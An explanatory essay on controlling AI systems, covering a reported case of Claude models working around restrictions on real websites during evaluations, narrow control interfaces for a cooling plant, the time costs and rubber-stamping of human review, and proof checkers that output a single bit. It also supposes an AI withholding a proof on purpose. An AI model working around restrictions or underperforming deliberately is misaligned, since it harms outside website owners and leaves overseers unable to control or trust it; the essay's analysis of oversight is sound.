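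Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Suspending an AI's internet access is a blunt but sensible limit. Through the internet, an AI can reach millions of other people's forms, accounts and machines, and nobody can check what each would do with every message. Removing the connection closes all those routes at once, provided no other connection remains. It also makes some tests less realistic, since an agent may behave differently when it has only a copy of the web.

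### What a narrow interface costs

Almost everything useful that an AI can do in a cooling plant involves a few temperatures, flows and switches, so engineers can give it a narrow interface and limit those settings without losing much. The same limits would suit a far more capable AI, because if every permitted setting is safe, it is safe whichever controller chooses it.

But a company that installed a general system this way would lose most of its benefit. An AI that could redesign the building's pipes, negotiate a cheaper electricity contract or repair its own software could not do so through 12 settings. If the company gave it a text channel for these jobs, the 12 settings would no longer limit what it could do.

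Asking people to review the text would restore some control but take time. Suppose an AI produces a design in minutes that would take an engineer eight hours, and a careful review takes two. However fast the AI becomes, each engineer can approve at most four designs in an eight-hour day, compared with completing one alone. A manager who wants more will be tempted to shorten the reviews. The Therac-25's operators also learned to approve requests without much thought, even though its messages were not written to persuade them.

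For some tasks, a simple program can check the AI's work. Suppose engineers want to know whether a control program could ever command two valves to open at the same time. An isolated AI could write a proof thousands of lines long that this can never happen, and a small proof checker could test it. The computer could then erase the proof and output only one bit, indicating whether the proof was valid. The engineers could trust a "yes" even if they didn't trust the AI, provided that the checker worked correctly and they had stated the problem correctly. A "no" would mean very little, because the AI might have failed to find a proof or chosen not to supply one.
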